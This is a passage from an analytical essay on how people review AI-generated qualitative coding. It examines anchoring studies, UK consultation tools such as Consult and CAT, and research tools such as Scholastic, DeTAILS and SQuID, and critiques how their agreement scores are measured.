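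The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. The differences between these groups and the others are uncertain, but a larger experiment found a similar pattern for attitudes to AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors than people who liked it. A department's AI enthusiasts may therefore be the reviewers least likely to correct an AI's coding.

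Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and these participants rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors as a result but also made fewer unnecessary changes, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A coding tool that makes reviewers find a replacement before removing a code would create a similar incentive to leave the code alone. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Neither did showing people three wrong figures at the start, which might have been expected to make them more alert to errors.

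The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions on the screen, which are the closest equivalent to a code stretched beyond its definition.

Deference to the AI may not be the only reason for the 31%, because many participants evidently did not understand the rules well enough to apply them, whether the AI was right or wrong. On another table, the AI's figure was correct, but people needed specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly. An experienced coder should do better than 31% because she would know her codebook better, but that advantage depends on her having used the definitions herself.

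### Newer models

The closest follow-up with recent models tests how well they code, not how people respond to their coding. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, apply a 72-item codebook to 2,560 messages from teachers to an AI assistant. None of the coders saw another's codes.

The team measured agreement by dividing the number of codes that both coders assigned to a message by the number that at least one of them assigned. Agreement averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, so the models had coded worse by the usual standard. An education expert then compared pairs of codings without knowing who had made them. In human–model pairs where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the human's coding 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference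 well within chance.

The result depended on the model. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coder in 58.8% of decisions, which was not significantly more than half, and the older GPT-4o in only 39.8%. A reviewer who drifts towards the codes of a model as good as her colleagues may lose little accuracy on average. Anchoring could therefore harm quality less now than when Choi and Schroeder ran their experiments. It would still affect scores, because a corrected answer key still contains the model's choices.

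An average can also hide codes on which the drift would do harm. The expert reviewed cases where only people or only models had applied a code. For teaching adapted to different levels of ability, the expert endorsed 86% of the human uses but 27% of the models', so models had often applied the code wrongly. For probing questions, the expert endorsed 65% of the models' uses and 23% of the human ones, so people had often missed valid cases. The percentages for single codes rest on small numbers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have judged the cases differently.

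Of the codes that the people assigned, 32% had not been assigned by any of the five models. The expert would not have endorsed all of these, but a reviewer who started from any of the models' codings would have had to think of them herself.

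## Civil servants checking AI themes in UK public consultations

British civil servants have reviewed AI coding on a much larger scale than the people in these experiments, and two of their tools, Consult and the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), have detailed public evaluations. Consult's reviewers correct ticked boxes. The Department for Transport developed CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, which researches AI and data science. CAT's users spend their time on the list of themes and may skip checking which themes the AI assigned to each response.

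### What reviewers see and do

When the Scottish Government used Consult in early 2025, four policy staff approved the themes. For each question they received a proposed list, a longer list from before the software's last round of merging, and three example responses per theme, later increased to ten at their request. They discussed changes as a group, an engineer updated the list with Consult's help, and they repeated this until everyone agreed. The staff told Makinson and colleagues that each round was as difficult as the last, partly because they could not edit the themes after signing them off. Six reviewers then divided up the responses and corrected which themes were ticked for each one.

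Consult used GPT-4o, according to *Consult* (2025), a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The model generated a reason for every theme it assigned, but some of the Scottish staff still wanted to know why it had placed certain responses under a theme.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a different routine, built on Google's Gemini models. CAT generates themes from several model runs over the same responses in different orders, then merges the duplicates. CAT also lists "golden insights", rare points that could matter to policy. Users then read a random sample of responses alongside the list. They keep, reword, merge, remove or add themes, and justify each decision in a comment. Several models then label each response with themes, and a label is kept only if a majority of the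 models assign it. Checking these results is optional, but users read responses again when they choose quotations for the final report.

The random sample is an advantage because it includes responses that fit none of the listed themes, which can help a reviewer notice what the list leaves out. Consult's examples don't help with this because the software has already matched them to a theme, though they do help a reviewer judge the themes on the list.

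CAT's developers built a calculator to suggest how many responses to read. In their example, a question has 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each found in at least 5% of responses, and the calculator recommends reading 120 to be about 95% confident that every theme appears at least once. The chance that a theme found in 5% of responses is absent from a random 120 is tiny:

0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 0.002

The chance that 120 responses include no example of a theme found in 1% of responses is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 0.30. A reader also has to recognise a theme when it appears. The remark about a neighbour who checks blood pressure looked significant only beside thirty similar ones, but a theme found in 5% of responses would appear about six times in 120. The department sensibly tells users to keep reading if they are still finding new themes.

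Users said that this review took an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, or about a minute and a half each. The fastest took 45 minutes and the slowest five hours. Long responses slowed them down, and they often wanted to discuss a change with a colleague.

### The Scottish consultation

The Scottish consultation was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and Consult processed more than 2,000 responses. Reviewers left its themes unchanged on 60% of the responses, and its average F1 score against the reviewers' corrected version was 0.76. The median review took 23 seconds.

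Responses that reviewers finished in under five seconds averaged 12 words and 0.07 changes, while those that took more than a minute averaged 138 words and 1.10 changes. Makinson and colleagues conclude that reviewers gave complex answers the time they needed. The figures do suggest that reviewers varied their pace, but changing a tick itself takes time, so even a reviewer who skimmed everything would have spent longer on the responses she changed.

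Makinson and colleagues also report that the corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which they consider more important for policy than exact counts. In their example question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After review, B was first with 329 and A second with 250. Each theme moved only one place, so the measure shows almost no change, but a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer.

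Consult was poor at recognising when no theme fitted. It used the "Other" label 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so Consult had recorded some people as giving no reason when their reason was missing from the list of themes. Reviewers also used "Other" for negative comments they could not place elsewhere, and sometimes because they had overlooked an existing theme, so not every "Other" marked a gap in the list.

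When the reviewers returned to these responses, they often found that the AI's original long list had covered them. They concluded that they should have trusted the AI's themes more and changed them less, and they recommended this to other departments. The evidence only partly supports that advice, because the long list dated from before the software's last round of merging. Some of the missing themes may have been lost at that step, and accepting the proposed list unchanged would not have restored them. Trusting the AI more would also be risky because the tool so rarely flags its own gaps. Makinson and colleagues suggest starting from the long list and giving reviewers better tools to shorten it, which would address the problem more directly.

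### Agreeing with the AI more than with each other

The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water industry regulation in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses, 96% of them through four campaigns. Its policy experts separately read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations.

According to the UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* (2025), Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts checked the results in 22 hours. Checking all 50,000 responses in that time would have allowed 1.6 seconds for each, so the experts must have checked a sample, as the Commission's account confirms.

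In the evaluation, two groups of reviewers started from Consult's themes and corrected them. Consult's F1 score was 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The government concluded that Consult was "at least as accurate and reliable as humans". However, starting from Consult's themes can by itself make each group agree more with Consult than with the other group. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) incorrectly described the groups as doing the same task manually.

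Suppose an AI codes 100 responses and two reviewers each change 30 of them, choosing which ones independently. Each reviewer then agrees with the AI on the other 70. On average, both leave 49 responses unchanged (0.7 × 0.7 × 100) and both change nine. If they make the same change to three of those nine, they agree with each other on 52 responses. These figures don't depend on the AI's accuracy, and would be the same if it had assigned themes at random, as long as each reviewer still changed only 30 responses.

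More generally, let k be the share of responses that each reviewer leaves unchanged, and m the chance that two reviewers who both change a response change it in the same way. Then

agreement with the AI = k

agreement between reviewers = k² + (1 − k)² × m

The first figure is larger whenever k is more than one half, even if reviewers who change the same response always agree on the change.

Real reviewers do not choose independently, because both tend to correct obvious mistakes. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of the water responses, and that at least one reviewer matched Consult exactly for 83%. If 64% and 69% are the figures for the two groups, both groups left the same 50% of responses unchanged (64 + 69 − 83). Independent choices would have given 44%, so the groups' changes overlapped somewhat more than they would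 have by chance.

The press release adds that the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. If that means they ended up with identical themes, they made the same change to only about 5% of responses, and in about nine-tenths of the cases where they agreed, both had left Consult's themes unaltered. The press release compares the 55% with the 83%, which favours Consult because it could match either of two groups, while each group could match only the other.

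The groups would have agreed with each other more than with Consult if they had made the same change more often than either group made a change alone. They made the same change to 5% of responses, while one group alone changed 14% and the other alone changed 19%. An AI that makes frequent, obvious mistakes could therefore fail this test if reviewers are careful enough to correct them in the same way, while a mediocre AI would pass easily if reviewers are hurried.

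### The welfare consultation

The largest evaluation covered a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to 17 questions. In the first phase, two reviewers checked each of 17,000 responses, and the two chose identical themes for 65% (F1 of 0.710). In the second, a single reviewer checked each of the other 70,738 responses, and Consult's themes were left unchanged for 73% (F1 of 0.816). The Incubator for AI, which published the evaluation, again concluded that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with each other.

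The reviewers again started from Consult's themes, and this time the two figures also come from different phases. Between the phases, policy experts gave further feedback on the themes, so the second-phase reviewers may have had a clearer list and less reason to change anything.

The phase can make a large difference to the scores, as it did in a campaign that Consult analysed separately. In the first phase, the two reviewers' F1 score against each other was about 0.48, and Consult's was about 0.46 against one and 0.42 against the other. In the second phase, Consult scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer. Comparing Consult's second-phase score with the reviewers' first-phase score, as the main evaluation does, would put Consult far ahead. Within the first phase it was slightly behind, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The low first-phase scores also suggest that these reviewers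 rejected much of what Consult proposed, so starting from the same proposals does not make reviewers accept them all.

The median review in the main consultation took 19 seconds. Responses reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words. At about four words a second, reading one would take eight seconds and leave roughly ten to consider the themes. That is enough time to check the ticked themes but not much to consider all the others. Reviewers still added themes 19,047 times and removed them only 6,498 times, so many of them were looking at more than the ticked themes. These counts do not measure how many missing themes they overlooked.

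Reviewers in the welfare consultation used "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses, while Scottish reviewers added "Other" to 14%, which suggests that the welfare list of themes had fewer gaps. The corrections moved themes by an average of half a place in the rankings, but that average excludes themes found in fewer than 5% of responses and compares Consult's ranking with a corrected version of the same ranking.

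In an early test described by DSIT, two policy advisers each identified the themes in 200 responses to each of three questions, apparently without seeing the AI's answers. A senior adviser supplied what she considered the correct themes. The two advisers matched her themes on 70% to 73% of responses, while the AI matched them on 62%. The advisers matched each other on 62%. With 600 responses, chance is unlikely to explain the AI's lower score, though its developers have worked on the tool since. On about 2.5% of their items, people made procedural mistakes that the AI did not, such as skipping part of a response. The test supports using Consult as a cheap first coder, but not the claim that it is at least as accurate as the policy staff who check it.

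### Two scores for the transport tool

The Department for Transport tested CAT against independent coding and review coding. In the live consultations, social researchers corrected the themes CAT had assigned to a sample of responses.

| | Independent coding | Review coding |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
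| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| Who wrote the themes | People | CAT, then revised by people |

The gap resembles the one in the anchoring experiments, and the department acknowledges that anchoring may have affected the corrected codes. But those experiments compared scores on the same texts, whereas these two columns come from different consultations. In eight of the 11 independently coded questions, crowdworkers both wrote and coded the responses, and a theme counted if at least two of three coders chose it. In the review coding, professionals coded real answers about driving tests and transport in Kharkiv. Themes that CAT drafted may also be easier for it to apply, because their descriptions are more explicit or fit the responses better.

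CAT's score also depends on the material being coded. On two of the three questions that the department's own researchers coded independently, its F1 was 0.86 and 0.90, close to the review-coding score, but on the third it was 0.71. Anchoring probably accounts for part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.93, but measuring how much would require people to code the same responses both independently and by review.

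CAT's developers also compared its agreement with people to people's agreement with one another.

| Responses | People with each other (kappa) | CAT with people (kappa) | How people coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight questions, crowdworkers | 0.46 | 0.50 | Independently |
| One question, department researchers | 0.77 | 0.60 | Independently |
| One question, Kharkiv survey | 0.75 | 0.92 | Corrected CAT's themes |

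The first row, which averages the eight questions, is a fair test, and CAT passes it narrowly. On every question, it agreed with crowdworkers slightly more than they agreed with one another. It did worse than two professional researchers working independently. It did better than professionals only in the Kharkiv survey, where it was compared with codes that someone had produced by correcting its own. The second and third rows each rest on only about 50 responses to a single question, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but the results fit the shared-start explanation well.

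Reviewing may raise agreement between people too. On the question with the kappa of 0.77, the two researchers had coded the same 50 responses separately. For the other two questions, each researcher coded one alone and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work. The department reports an agreement of 0.99 for these but does not specify the measure. If 0.99 is a kappa, the rise is large, but if it is the share of matching codes, there is hardly any rise, because the comparable figure for separate coding is 0.97.

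Theme generation has a similar difficulty. CAT found 75% of the themes on lists that people drew up independently, but 90% of those on lists that users approved after starting from CAT's own. The department says that with human review, the chance of finding every main theme approaches 100%, but this necessarily follows from its scoring method, which treats the reviewed list as the complete set of themes. In two of the live projects, reviewers added no main themes. CAT might have found them all, or the reviewers might have stopped noticing what was missing. A colleague could help settle which by independently drawing up a list from the same sample.

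Independent coding also gives a better check for unequal treatment. In the welfare consultation, reviewers changed Consult's themes about equally often for disabled people (27.0%) and non-disabled people (27.6%). These similar rates suggest equal treatment only if reviewers were equally good at spotting Consult's mistakes for both groups. The Department for Transport compared CAT's coding with independent coding of answers from about 1,200 people. F1 was 0.01 lower (give or take about 0.04) for those whose main language was not English, so a large gap is unlikely among similar respondents. But the participants came from a crowdsourcing site, whose users probably write better English than some people who respond to consultations.

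### When the model is certain and wrong

A reviewer could save time if the software indicated which codes were doubtful. Language models seem to offer a way to do this, because they calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as they produce text. CAT's model answered "True" or "False" for each theme and response, and its developers expected the probability of that answer to be lower when the answer was wrong. Users could then have treated a low probability as a warning.

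The model gave probabilities near 100% to all the answers the developers tested, including those that human reviewers rejected. The developers explain that the probability measures how likely the model is to produce a particular word after a particular prompt, not how likely the theme is to be correct. Experienced coders could disagree about whether the mother in the clinic example is going without care, even if the model gave "True" a probability of 99.9%.

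The computers on flight 447 could have displayed a useful warning that the crew never saw, but here the model's stated confidence did not provide one. The developers tested only one-word answers, so other ways of asking a model for its confidence may work better. They suggest that future work examine responses on which several models disagree.

For now, CAT gives users a confidence interval for the share of responses that contain each theme. It draws 1,000 random resamples from the coded responses, recalculates the share each time, and reports the range of the middle 95% of those shares. The interval reflects how much the share could vary if different people had responded, but it doesn't account for coding errors, because the resamples contain the same errors as the original data.

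This matters most in large consultations, where a user who took the interval as a measure of CAT's accuracy would be far too confident. The consultation on driving test bookings had an average of 25,600 responses per question. If CAT assigned a theme to 20% of them, the interval would run from about 19.5% to 20.5%. But if CAT had missed a tenth of the responses that belonged to the theme and added none by mistake, the correct share would be about 22%.

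### Why checking the codes became optional

The Department for Transport's web page *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, published in December 2025, describes CAT as having "robust human oversight". The department requires that oversight for the list of themes and the final report, but not for the coding in between.

The department argues that because people choose whether to respond to a consultation, 47% of responses does not represent 47% of the public, and a common view does not necessarily deserve more weight than a rare one. Its guidance therefore encourages analysts to write that a view was dominant instead of giving an exact percentage. It also notes that people make coding errors too. If the exact counts matter little, staff can use their time better by checking that no theme is missing and reading responses for the report. The department considers CAT's mapping scores and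 confidence intervals good enough to justify accepting some error in the codes.

Much of this is persuasive, since correcting ticks cannot add missing themes to the list. A user who spends a minute and a half on each response in a random sample also probably learns more about the consultation than one who spends 19 seconds approving ticks. The theme review keeps the user in practice at reading raw text, which is close to the regular hands-on work Bainbridge recommended.

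The argument is weakest in its reliance on CAT's accuracy. The intervals leave out coding errors, and the 0.93 comes from codes that people corrected. Against independent coders, F1 fell as low as 0.62 on one question, where the coders had also chosen, on average, only 56% of the themes CAT assigned to a response. CAT agreed more closely with the coders on the order of themes, with an average correlation of 0.86 and a low of 0.51 on a question where many themes were almost equally common. Broad statements about which views dominated would therefore usually be right despite CAT's errors, but statements about a particular theme might not be.

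Errors in the codes can also affect what people read later, because an official looking for a quotation on a theme will open the responses CAT assigned to that theme, not the ones it missed. Users did notice some misreadings, including reversed sentiment and themes that CAT had inferred without enough evidence. One asked the department to explain the tool's limitations so reviewers could look out for them.

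The Scottish reviewers also wanted to keep some checks without reviewing every response. Makinson and colleagues propose running the mapping on a small sample while staff are still revising the themes. This would be a good compromise, because most of the problems in Scotland came from a few themes. On the example question, theme A accounted for 84 of the 148 removals, and a modest sample would have exposed this before Consult coded the rest.

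The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, and could save the department between £1.5 million and £4 million a year. The government estimates that Consult could save 75,000 days of manual work a year, which costs £20 million. Software can also code every response to a large consultation, whereas some departments code only a sample by hand.

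Despite the savings, it remains unclear how much officials should read. In its record, DSIT mentions legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that officials properly read and consider all responses. For a smaller consultation on digital inclusion, staff still had to read all 800 responses to write the full report. When the Incubator for AI and the charity Nesta asked 144 members of the public about Consult, the participants strongly supported it and welcomed its built-in human oversight. Their support would count for less if reviewers had little chance of finding the tool's mistakes.

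Consult is still being piloted in 2026. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, it has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and the government plans to offer it to every central department from 2027, subject to further testing. In September, Consult had a waiting list and was closed to new consultations, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult* page. The most recent evaluation listed for the tool in *Insights* is from September 2025.

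Further testing would be a good chance to have staff code some responses without seeing Consult's themes. In DSIT's early test, coding the sample by hand took about six hours, roughly a quarter of the time experts spent checking Consult's work for the water review.

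## Visual tools that keep the researcher coding

Consult's reviewers start from boxes that the AI has already ticked. Some academic tools leave the coding to the researcher and help with other work, such as finding more text to read. Others let an AI code first but try to make its coding easy to correct. If Endsley and Kiris are right that active processing keeps people aware of a situation, researchers who do their own coding should know their material better and be harder to mislead. The designers have mostly studied whether people like these tools and feel in control, and have rarely tested whether people notice the software's mistakes.

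### A map without labels

*Scholastic* (Hong, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for interpreting text collections too large for one person to read. The tool is an example of visual analytics, software that combines computation with interactive displays so people can explore and interpret data.

The tool's design is based on earlier interviews with researchers who interpret text for a living. They did not want software to lead the analysis. They feared that a ready-made summary would anchor them, and that labels built from the most frequent words would determine what they saw as important before they had read anything. One said of the software, "it doesn't know what my research questions are." They were more willing to use software to select which documents to read, since they couldn't read them all, but many wanted its help only after they had made some progress themselves.

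Scholastic has three screens. One of them, the Document Map, looks like a map of countries. Each document is a small hexagon, and borders enclose regions of documents that use similar words. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out keywords and topic labels so that a scholar has to look at the documents to find out what a region contains. She can point at a hexagon to see its title, right-click for the first 1,000 characters, or ask for a random sample.

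Clicking on a hexagon opens the Document Reader, where the scholar codes by hand. She highlights a passage, types a new code or reuses an earlier one, and can add a note explaining her choice. The software then lists the main words in the passage, and she selects those that matter to the code. The model learns from these keywords. A pin on the map marks each document she has coded, and the pin's colour shows the code's category.

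The third screen, the Code Examiner, displays two codes side by side with their notes and passages, so the researcher can reword the codes or put them in the same category. It also shows clusters of related words. Clicking on a cluster opens the 30 documents where it is most prominent, for her to read and code.

### How the model learns from codes

To find the clusters, Scholastic uses a hierarchical stochastic block model. This treats the collection as a network that links each document to the words in it. Let A_ij be the number of times that word i occurs in document j. The model looks for a division b of the words and documents into clusters that is probable given all these counts, or

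P(b | A)

There are far too many possible divisions to try them all, so the software starts with one and makes random changes, favouring those that raise the probability. It clusters words and documents together at several levels of detail and sets the number of clusters automatically.

The scholar's coding adds a second layer to the network, in which words are linked to codes and codes to categories. The same words appear in both layers, and the model must cluster them to fit both. Keywords that she has given the same code therefore always stay in the same cluster, though other words can join them. Since the documents are clustered by their words, her codes can also change the map.

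Suppose a researcher codes the comment "My neighbour does my blood pressure now" as informal care, and selects "neighbour" and "pressure" as keywords. After the next update, those two words share a cluster. If "daughter" and "dressing" occur in similar comments, the model may add them to it. Clicking the cluster would then bring up comments about relatives changing dressings, which would help her find missed themes.

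The model would probably help less with the mother who "doesn't need to see the doctor that often anyway". It only counts words, and hers are too ordinary to set her comment apart. It also allows each word only one code, so "appointment" could not be a keyword for both a difficult journey and going without care.

### Ninety minutes with recipe blogs

Hong and colleagues tested Scholastic with two researchers who had published interpretive work on text. Each spent 90 minutes studying how food prompts stories about relationships in 2,615 recipe blog posts. They had no tutorial and talked aloud as they worked.

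Both users were able to navigate the tool. One chose posts from the map and named its regions, such as "Meat-topia" and "Grandma's Cookie Empire", to remember what each contained. The other started with ten random posts. Both guessed that the keywords were meant to teach the model.

The learning itself was tested much less, because an update took about 11 minutes and only one of the researchers had time to see the result. This researcher expected posts with the same code to move together on the map. The posts were still scattered, so the researcher proposed to keep coding in the hope that clearer patterns would emerge, but also said that seeing the clusters respond to their codes made the model more trustworthy. Trust apparently rose even though the researcher had not expected the result and could not yet explain it, which is a good reason not to use trust as a measure of quality.

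Hong and colleagues looked for varied ways of choosing documents and for signs that the machine learning did not interrupt close reading, because their interviewees had described these needs. They did not test whether Scholastic leads to better findings, and proposed a longer study to compare research outcomes.

Scholastic never proposes codes, so a scholar using it can't approve a bad AI code, but she depends on the software to choose some of her reading. If she keeps opening the 30 documents closest to her own keywords, she will mostly find more of what she has already coded, much as the doctors in the drug experiment kept finding support for the AI's labels. The random sample is the obvious protection, provided she keeps using it after the clusters become useful.

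Lee, Bucci and colleagues (2026), in *Crystallizing Schemas with Teleoscope*, also use software to help researchers select documents and stay "close to the data". Across three deployments, they found that it made users more confident that they had searched thoroughly enough. Someone could check whether this confidence was justified by reading a random sample of the documents the users left out.

### Who codes first

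Scholastic's model could only group words, but language models can write plausible codes and themes. Designers of newer tools have therefore had to decide when the researcher should see the model's codes and themes.

| Tool | Who codes first | What the researcher sees | How she rejects a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholastic | Researcher | Whole documents that she opens | The tool suggests no codes |
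| ThemeViz | Researcher | Text she has coded, then several versions of the themes | Prefers another version |
| DeTAILS | AI | Codes with quotations and explanations; full posts on request | Edits it, deletes it or asks the AI to try again |
| SQuID | AI | Short items, each with an AI label | Clicks a button, and the AI tries again |
| ITA–GPT | AI | Quotations with their location, context and an explanation | Types an instruction or edits the output |

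ThemeViz, which Daye Kang and colleagues presented in 2025, is the closest of the newer tools to Scholastic. The researcher codes by hand before a language model offers several versions of the themes, so she has already read the text and formed her own view of it. Because the versions differ, she has no single answer to accept. In *SQuID*, Wu, Maillet and colleagues (2026), who built a competing tool, group ThemeViz with systems that rely on language models and offer very limited interaction. In their comparison, users set the number of themes and a prompt before the model runs, and do not guide it along the way.

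DeTAILS starts earlier in the analysis. Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) built it for large collections of Reddit posts. The researcher supplies her research questions and a few relevant papers, and the AI suggests concepts to look for. After she edits these, the AI codes a subset of the posts and she corrects the result. It then applies her revised codebook to the rest, sorts the codes into groups and proposes themes. At the last two steps, she can drag codes from one group to another or use "Redo with feedback" to tell the AI what to change.

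The software also searches the original post for every quotation and discards any that it can't find word for word. This removes invented quotations, like those Jowsey's team found in Copilot's work, and spares the researcher a tedious check. The AI can still stretch a code to fit a genuine quotation or reverse the quotation's sentiment, so she has to look for those errors herself.

SQuID supports affinity diagramming, in which people sort notes into groups and name the groups as patterns emerge. It sends GPT-4 up to 75 short items at a time, and the researcher reviews each batch before the next one is sent. If she rejects a label, the item returns to the pool and gets a new label in a later batch. Once the AI has labelled everything, the software merges labels with nearly the same meaning. The researcher can then run the process again on the labels to build broader themes.

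The model loses less material when it works in small batches. When Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) 431 survey items at once, it left 129 ungrouped. SQuID, which uses small batches, left out 16 with the same model. This is a useful gain in completeness, but it doesn't show that the groups were any better. Because the model processes only one batch at a time, it can't group a remark in the first batch with a related one in the fifth.

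*Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (Nyaaba, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ITA–GPT, a conversational tool, on interviews about teacher education in Ghana. The tool extracts exact phrases from a transcript and prompts the researcher for permission before turning them into codes and then themes. It gives each phrase's location and a reason for choosing it, so the researcher can go straight back to the transcript. When one researcher asked whether the codes covered the whole transcript, the tool matched each paragraph to its coded extracts and flagged paragraphs that had none. This check can find skipped paragraphs, but a paragraph that already has a code may still need more.

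### Changes to codes and themes

Eighteen researchers tested DeTAILS, six of them with less than a year's experience of thematic analysis and six with more than four. Each analysed 30 Reddit posts and their comments from a forum they knew. Sharma and colleagues then calculated F1 scores between the AI's output and the researchers' revised versions.

| Stage | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Suggested concepts | 0.86 |
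| Definitions of the concepts | 0.98 |
| First coding | 0.90 |
| Coding with the revised codebook | 0.97 |
| Grouping the codes | 0.90 |
| Themes | 1.00 |

They describe this as strong alignment between the AI and the researchers. But the researchers' versions began as the AI's, so these scores are circular in the same way as those from review coding in the British consultations. The scores are better read as a measure of how little the researchers changed the AI's versions.

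The score for themes is the most striking, because none of the 18 researchers made a change that the score measures. The themes may have been good, since they were built from codes the researchers had already corrected, or the researchers may have been tired or short of alternatives after seeing the analysis develop in the AI's terms. The scores can't be used to tell these explanations apart. According to the logs, the researchers spent most of their time reworking the first codes and little on the themes, although most of the interpretation happens in the themes.

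In SQuID's study, thirteen people with between two months' and seven years' experience of affinity diagramming used the tool on data they had previously analysed by hand. On average, they accepted 83% of the labels. Eleven people accepted between 76% and 100%, and the other two accepted 43% and 15%. Those two made 184 of the 319 rejections in this task.

Wu and colleagues think that the two were correcting the AI more actively, but they also report other reasons for the rejections, so the rejections alone don't show that the two were more careful than the rest. The person who accepted 15% had wanted to group product reviews by sentiment, but SQuID had grouped them by source, which this person considered irrelevant rather than wrong. The person who accepted 43% wanted to know the reasons for some labels, found that the tool would explain them only at the end, and rejected whole categories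 instead.

A high acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. One participant rejected eight of 308 items in a task that lasted about 20 minutes, or about four seconds per item, including any time spent waiting for the model. Someone who knows the data may be able to spot a bad label that quickly, but would hardly have time to reconsider what each item meant.

In a practice task, several participants forgot they could reject labels until a researcher reminded them. SQuID treats a label as accepted unless the user clicks to reject it, so the record is the same whether the user agreed with the label or forgot they could reject it.

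The three researchers who used ITA–GPT made 38 substantive changes and comments. Two of them made 15 each, and the third made eight. Together, they reworded 18 phrases or codes, wrote 12 comments, added five codes or quotations, and deleted or replaced three. These counts can't be converted into a rejection rate without the number of codes the tool offered.

Some of the changes were substantial. One researcher changed the tool's description of extra lesson preparation from taking time and effort to "emotional labor and professional strain". Another rejected the category "Professional (dis)engagement" because the interviewee was still working hard under difficult conditions. A researcher noticed that the tool had paraphrased a speaker where it was supposed to quote, and insisted on the exact words. All three researchers knew Ghanaian education and had experience of qualitative research. One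 appears to have been an author of the paper, so they may have been more attentive than ordinary users.

### From constructing to checking

One SQuID user said they would normally read an item, think about it, write a label and then check it, but SQuID left them only the last step. Five said this encouraged shallow reading, in which they scanned the labels without dwelling on the items. Another thought a lazy researcher could have students collect interviews, run the transcripts through the tool and finish the diagram without knowing what had happened in the study.

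This is close to Kaber and Endsley's definition of passive information processing, even when the researcher reviews 75 items at a time. The checkpoints give her more opportunities to disagree, but at each one she still sees the AI's label before she has thought of her own.

Two participants objected to this order. One normally leaves groups unnamed until every item has a place, because naming a group early influences what goes into it next. SQuID names the groups in the first batch, before the researcher has seen the rest of the data.

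The AI's different starting point sometimes helped. One participant had already published an analysis of their data, and SQuID proposed a group about distrust of AI that cut across the published categories. The participant thought it would have been a better theme than the original. Having analyzed the data by hand, they had more to compare the suggestion with than someone new to the data would, which helped them judge it. ThemeViz also puts analysis by hand first.

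Preparing the data can also keep people familiar with it. SQuID needs short, self-contained items, and one participant said reading the material to produce them was enough to start building a picture of it. A team that used software to split up its transcripts would save time but skip this reading.

DeTAILS lets people change much more than SQuID does, but its users also spent most of their effort on checking. They finished in about 33 minutes, or just over a minute per post, including the time spent on comments, concepts, the codebook and themes. Sharma and colleagues compare this with the seven or eight hours that manual analysis typically takes, although nobody in the study coded by hand. One experienced researcher said that for a real study she would probably spend a week checking the results. If others did the same, much of the time saved would be lost.

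"Redo with feedback" has a similar weakness, because it returns the researcher to checking the AI's work. She can easily reject the AI's output by saying what is wrong, but the AI then writes the replacement. Dragging a code to a different theme takes more work, but it requires her to decide where the code belongs.

Sharma and colleagues had hoped to support reflexive analysis, but they found that participants mostly questioned the AI's output rather than their own assumptions, and that the work looked more like applying a codebook. In the 2026 version of the paper, they report this in the abstract and present the study partly as an account of why such tools fall short of reflexive analysis. They recommend letting researchers switch the AI off at any stage. One participant had asked for something similar, preferring to do the first part of the coding alone and then have the AI add to it.

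The evidence that these designs keep people engaged is mixed. Scholastic builds engagement into its procedure by requiring people to read and code. The three researchers who used ITA–GPT were clearly engaged, but each had only one transcript, on a subject they knew well. SQuID's users had the least to do for each item, and several of them said this made them less engaged.

### Feeling in control and finding mistakes

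SQuID's users gave it 4.1 out of 10 for the range of control it offered, compared with about 6.4 for both usefulness and usability. They could reject a label but not reword it or move an item to another group. For some, control also affected whether they could honestly present the analysis as their own. One participant rated the effort of using the tool as zero but said they would have preferred two, because some effort would have made them accountable for the result. Another said they could not defend the groups to an advisor if the only reason for them was that the AI had decided.

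Users were much happier with DeTAILS. They rated its usefulness at 4.2 out of 5 and their workload at 26 out of 100, and reported feeling "in the driver's seat". But they left its themes unchanged, while SQuID's users, who felt less in control, rejected about one label in six on average. The studies show that someone can feel in control of an analysis while changing very little of it. They can't establish that feeling in control makes people less critical, because they used different models, data and tasks.

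Even the number of rejections doesn't reveal how many mistakes people found. Let e be the share of the AI's suggestions that are wrong, d the share of wrong suggestions that the researcher rejects, and f the share of good ones she rejects. Then

rejection rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

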